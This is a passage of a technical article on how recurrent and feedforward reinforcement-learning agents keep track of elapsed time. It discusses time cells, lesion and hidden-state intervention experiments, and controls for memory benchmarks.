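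Agents trained on either task had both time cells and ramping cells, though ramping cells were more common in the duration comparison task. Agents trained on duration comparison first then learned the working-memory task easily. When the order was reversed, success depended heavily on the random seed, which suggests that the two tasks led to different solutions even though both produced time cells.

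In untrained networks, almost every unit qualified as a time cell and none as a ramping cell. After a stimulus disappears, a recurrent network's activity keeps changing for a while, and it changes in the same way on every trial. A unit's activity at step 5 therefore differs reliably from its activity at step 10, which is enough to qualify it as a time cell.

These time cells could have arisen without training, but a trained agent may still use them. Deverett and colleagues' frozen LSTM suggested that random recurrent activity can support timing. Wang and colleagues add evidence from other memory tasks. On four games, agents with a frozen linear recurrent unit scored 0.464 on average, and agents with trained recurrent weights scored 0.458. A frozen GRU reached about 89% of the trained GRU's score.

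### Why an agent might track time it doesn't need

In the working-memory task, the agent can wait for the choices to appear without knowing how long the delay has lasted. Lin and colleagues suspected that it tracked time to estimate its future reward, which the learning algorithm requires. With their discount factor of 0.99, a reward 40 steps away is worth 0.99^40, or 0.67. This value rises steadily towards 1 during the delay, so any network that estimates it correctly must contain activity that ramps.

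To test this, they gave the value estimate and the policy separate networks, each with its own LSTM. Many of these agents failed to learn. In those that succeeded, the value network had many time cells and ramping cells, and its units behaved almost identically after left and right stimuli. The policy network's units oscillated, hardly any ramped, and most responded differently to left and right. So the policy network held what the agent needed to choose, while most of the ramping served the value estimate, which an agent no longer needs once it is trained.

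Deverett and colleagues' agents use one controller for both the policy and the value estimate, so part of the LSTM's apparent counter might come from estimating value, though a calculation suggests that this can't explain all of it. Just after Ready, the sample interval could be anything from 10 to 100 frames, so a perfect agent is on average 110 frames from its reward. If 50 frames pass without a Set cue, the interval must be 60 to 100 frames, and the average distance is still 110 frames. The discounted value of the reward therefore falls only slightly during the sample, from about 0.39 after Ready to 0.33 after 90 frames, while the LSTM's main component rises steadily.

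After Set, however, the two are harder to separate. The reward is then worth 0.90 after a 10-frame sample and 0.37 after a 100-frame one, and its value climbs towards 1 as the answer approaches. Turned upside down, this looks much like the LSTM's component, which starts higher for longer intervals and falls. (The sign of a principal component is arbitrary.)

### Lesioning and silencing

Lin and colleagues then disabled units in two ways. To lesion a unit, they set its hidden state and cell state to zero at every step, which also changed the activity of the rest of the LSTM because it no longer received the unit's signal. To silence a unit, they let the whole LSTM run normally and set the unit to zero only in the copy of the LSTM's activity that they passed to the later layers. Silencing therefore removes only the unit's direct contribution to the choice.

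The researchers disabled between 5 and 125 units at a time, with 50 random selections per agent for each type of cell. In both tasks, lesioning time cells, ramping cells or randomly chosen units reduced accuracy equally, until it approached chance. Silencing also had equal effects on all three groups, but it took many more units to reduce accuracy. The researchers conclude that time cells and ramping cells matter largely because these cells keep the rest of the network's activity on course, and that the agent's choice depends on many units at once.

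The equal drops are weaker evidence than they seem, because a random selection consists mostly of units that also carry information about the stimulus and the time. In the duration comparison, 5,889 of the 6,400 units in the 50 agents carried significant information of this kind. The experiment shows that units labelled "time cells" aren't especially important, but it can't show that the agent could do without information about time, because no selection removed that information and left everything else in place.

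Lin and colleagues also trained a linear decoder to estimate the elapsed time from the units' activity on correct trials, then applied it to incorrect ones. It was equally accurate on both. *Time cell encoding is decoupled from time perception* (Huang, Lin and Richards, 2022), an early version of the work, reported the same result with four agents and a larger LSTM, decoding the elapsed time with 99.56% accuracy. A study of rats had also found that neurons in the striatum tracked time equally well whether or not the rat judged it correctly. Lin and colleagues infer that encoding time and judging it are separate.

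But in an artificial agent, the result may follow from the set-up. Lin and colleagues describe no noise in the stimuli, they kept the weights fixed, and they reset the LSTM to zero after every trial. The LSTM's activity should therefore be the same on every trial for as long as the first stimulus lasts, whatever the agent later chooses. The agent draws its choice at random from the policy's probabilities, so it can answer wrongly without any error in its timing. The same comparison is more informative in a rat, because its neural activity varies from trial to trial.

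Lin and colleagues' last experiment comes closest to the case of the moving gaze. They ran the working-memory task in a triangular arena where the agent could walk around during the delay. The agent's LSTM again contained units that looked like time cells and ramping cells. But when the researchers shuffled the time, stimulus or location in their data, only shuffling the location significantly reduced the information the units carried. So even in a recurrent agent, a unit that seems to track time may mainly track the agent's location.

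### Changing one record at a time

Recordings can suggest where the memory might be, and interventions can test the suggestion. Suppose four agents behave identically in normal trials. They all move their gaze along the two rows and answer a 60-frame sample after 60 frames. One times the interval using only its gaze position, and another uses only a count in its hidden state. A third averages the two records, and the fourth looks at the target only when both have run down to zero, so whichever takes longer determines when it answers.

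A researcher can push the gaze during the sample, hold it still, or erase the visible trace by putting the gaze in the same place at Set on every trial. The researcher can also reset the hidden state to what it was just after Ready, or swap in the hidden state from a trial with a different sample interval. If the gaze can speed up when it has to, the agents should answer after this many frames:

| Intervention in a 60-frame trial | Gaze only | Count only | Average | Longer of the two |
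|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Push the gaze back 10 columns during the sample | 50 | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| Hold the gaze still for the last 30 frames of the sample | 30 | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| Put the gaze at column 30 at Set | 30 | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| Reset the hidden state halfway through the sample | 60 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| At Set, swap in the hidden state from a 90-frame trial | 60 | 90 | 75 | 90 |
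| Push the gaze back 10 columns and reset the hidden state | 50 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

In the last column, neither pushing the gaze nor resetting the hidden state affects the agent's answer, so a researcher who ran only these two tests might wrongly conclude that the agent uses neither record. Either record can compensate for a change in the other, so the dependence appears only when both change or when one becomes longer.

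An agent may also use the two records one after the other. It could count during the sample, choose a speed at Set and then move its gaze to the target at that speed. If the target is 30 columns away and the wait is 60 frames, the gaze moves half a column per frame. Pushing the gaze during the sample would not change the answer if the gaze was back in place by Set. But pushing it 5 columns closer to the target during the wait would make the agent answer 10 frames early. The researcher therefore has to intervene both before and after Set.

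Blanking the screen during the sample is a less reliable way to remove the trace, because the gaze might keep moving behind the blank screen. When the picture came back, the gaze position would still record the elapsed time. Moving the gaze to a fixed position at Set avoids this, and serves the same purpose as the control Martin and colleagues proposed, a copy of the environment without its traces.

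The interventions' effects also have to be large enough to detect. The trained feedforward agent's answers have a standard deviation of about 20 frames. To measure a shift of 10 frames with a standard error of about 3.3 frames, a researcher would need about 72 trials with the push and 72 without, which is a small number for a simulated agent.

### Recent experiments on hidden states

A reset or a swap can change an agent's behaviour just by putting its network into an unfamiliar state. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) reports an example. Its agents combine a buffer of recent steps with a recurrent summary of everything earlier. When the researchers kept resetting the summary but left the buffer intact, the benefit of the summary disappeared on every benchmark. On a counting task and a long maze, the agents also did much worse than agents trained without a summary. They had learned to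 rely on the summary and did not fall back on the simpler strategy that the other agents had found.

Resetting a trained agent's memory can exaggerate how much the task needs memory. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of trials normally and in 30% when its memory is reset, while an agent trained without memory succeeds in 60%. The reset lowers the success rate by 60 percentage points, but training without memory lowers it by only 30.

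A swap is more informative because it should produce a particular new answer. The counting agent in the table should answer after 90 frames when it receives the hidden state from a 90-frame trial. An answer after 20 frames, or none at all, would show only that the swap had disturbed it. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) applies this distinction to robots. The researchers stop a robot partway through a task, keep its current input fixed and replace only its stored history, using history from another episode or, as a control, from the same one. The equivalent control for the timing agents would be a swap between two 60-frame trials, which should leave the answer at 60.

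Transplanting a hidden state can also show that it holds what an agent has found out during an episode. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), agents typically needed about 250 steps to settle into successful behaviour. Agents that started with a hidden state saved after that point typically needed about 50. Randomising only the few dimensions of this state that the analysis had identified as most important raised the typical time back to about 250 steps.

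The most precise test is to write new content into the hidden state. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this with a recurrent agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. The researchers altered patterns in its cell state that seemed to represent the routes it planned for itself and for the boxes, which changed the agent's behaviour over whole episodes. In an agent that reproduces intervals, one could add 0.10 to the count at Set. If 0.01 represents one frame and the agent uses the count, it should wait 10 frames longer. This would test whether the agent uses the count as a measure of time, which silencing a group of units would not.

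### Counting action sequences

Without access to a network's activations, a researcher has to rely on behaviour. For its kitchen tasks, *Chronocooked* proposes counting the different action sequences that an agent performs while the soup cooks, when it starts from different positions. If the agent always performs the same sequence, such as walking up and down a certain number of times, the researchers infer that it uses the movements to keep time, which they call embodied timing. If the sequences vary, they infer that it may be keeping time internally.

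The larger recurrent agents performed many different sequences and checked the oven later when the soup took longer. The feedforward agent performed few different sequences, but it also began trying the oven almost at once, so the lack of variety doesn't show that it used its movements to keep time. *Chronocooked* inconsistently describes this agent as lacking any timekeeping in one place and as relying on embodied timing in another.

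The measure can mistake an internal clock for an embodied one, and vice versa. An agent that stands next to the oven and counts to 12 in its hidden state performs the same sequence every time, twelve waits and then a check, so it would score one, like an agent with an embodied clock. A feedforward agent in a larger kitchen might have to cross six squares to reach the oven, moving on or waiting with equal probability at each step. It would take 12 steps on average, and its position would be its only clock, but the order of its moves and waits would differ on almost every trial, so it would score high, like an agent with an internal clock.

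The measure is still useful for deciding what to test next. The smallest LSTM performed few different sequences when it had to check the oven at an exact step, and two of its runs handled more cooking times than the larger LSTMs did. *Chronocooked* tentatively suggests that a fixed routine may be better for exact timing. Moving one of these agents to another square halfway through its routine would show whether it depends on the routine to keep time or merely repeats it while counting.

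### Better controls for memory benchmarks

A benchmark for memory usually compares a recurrent agent with a feedforward one. If the recurrent agent does better, the difference might come from its size, its ease of training or a simple clock. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates these possibilities in a set of small grid worlds. It compares an ordinary LSTM with two main controls:

- The same LSTM with its state reset to zero before every step, during both training and testing. It has the same weights to learn but no memory.
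- A feedforward network of about the same size that receives the time since the start of the episode as an extra input.

If the LSTM beats the version with resets but not the network with the clock, its advantage may come only from knowing the time. Before these runs, the researchers decided to count only differences of at least 15 percentage points. The version with resets learns without memory from the beginning, so it avoids the problem of a trained agent suddenly losing something it relies on.

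These controls remove or replace only internal memory. An agent that can move might still use its position, which would make the task seem to need less memory than it does. A benchmark with moving agents therefore needs a version that occasionally shifts the agent to a random place, or one that holds it still. If a feedforward agent does well, the designers should check for traces before they conclude that the task doesn't depend on the past.

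### When the layout changes

Where an agent keeps its record of elapsed time also affects what can disrupt that record. The feedforward agent's gaze path depends on the monitor's layout, and a reviewer of Deverett and colleagues' paper asked whether the LSTM had learned to cope with different locations.

Suppose that a trained policy works perfectly in the two-row clock, and someone then moves the Go target from column 0 to column 20 of the lower row. After a 60-frame sample, the gaze starts from column 60 and reaches the target 40 frames later, 20 frames too early. After a 10-frame sample, it starts from column 10, moves left and never reaches the target.

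An agent that counts internally would still measure the sample correctly, but it might also answer at the wrong time. If it has learned to start moving 15 frames before the end of the wait, and the new target takes 25 frames to reach, it will be 10 frames late. To answer on time, it would have to learn to take the distance into account.

Changing the background could disrupt an agent's timing even if the target stays in place. The feedforward agent works out its gaze position from the picture, so a new background might make it misread the time. An LSTM's gates also receive information from the picture, so unfamiliar images could disturb its count. Pednekar and colleagues' agent kept time perfectly in front of a blank video but lost some of its reward when the frames were random.

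If the gaze sticks for 30 frames during the sample, a clock based on gaze position loses those frames, while an internal count continues. The internal count therefore works better in the interval task, because the lost frames are part of the interval. But for the robot that had to repeat a movement, the failures occurred because its memory kept growing during a pause that was not part of the task.
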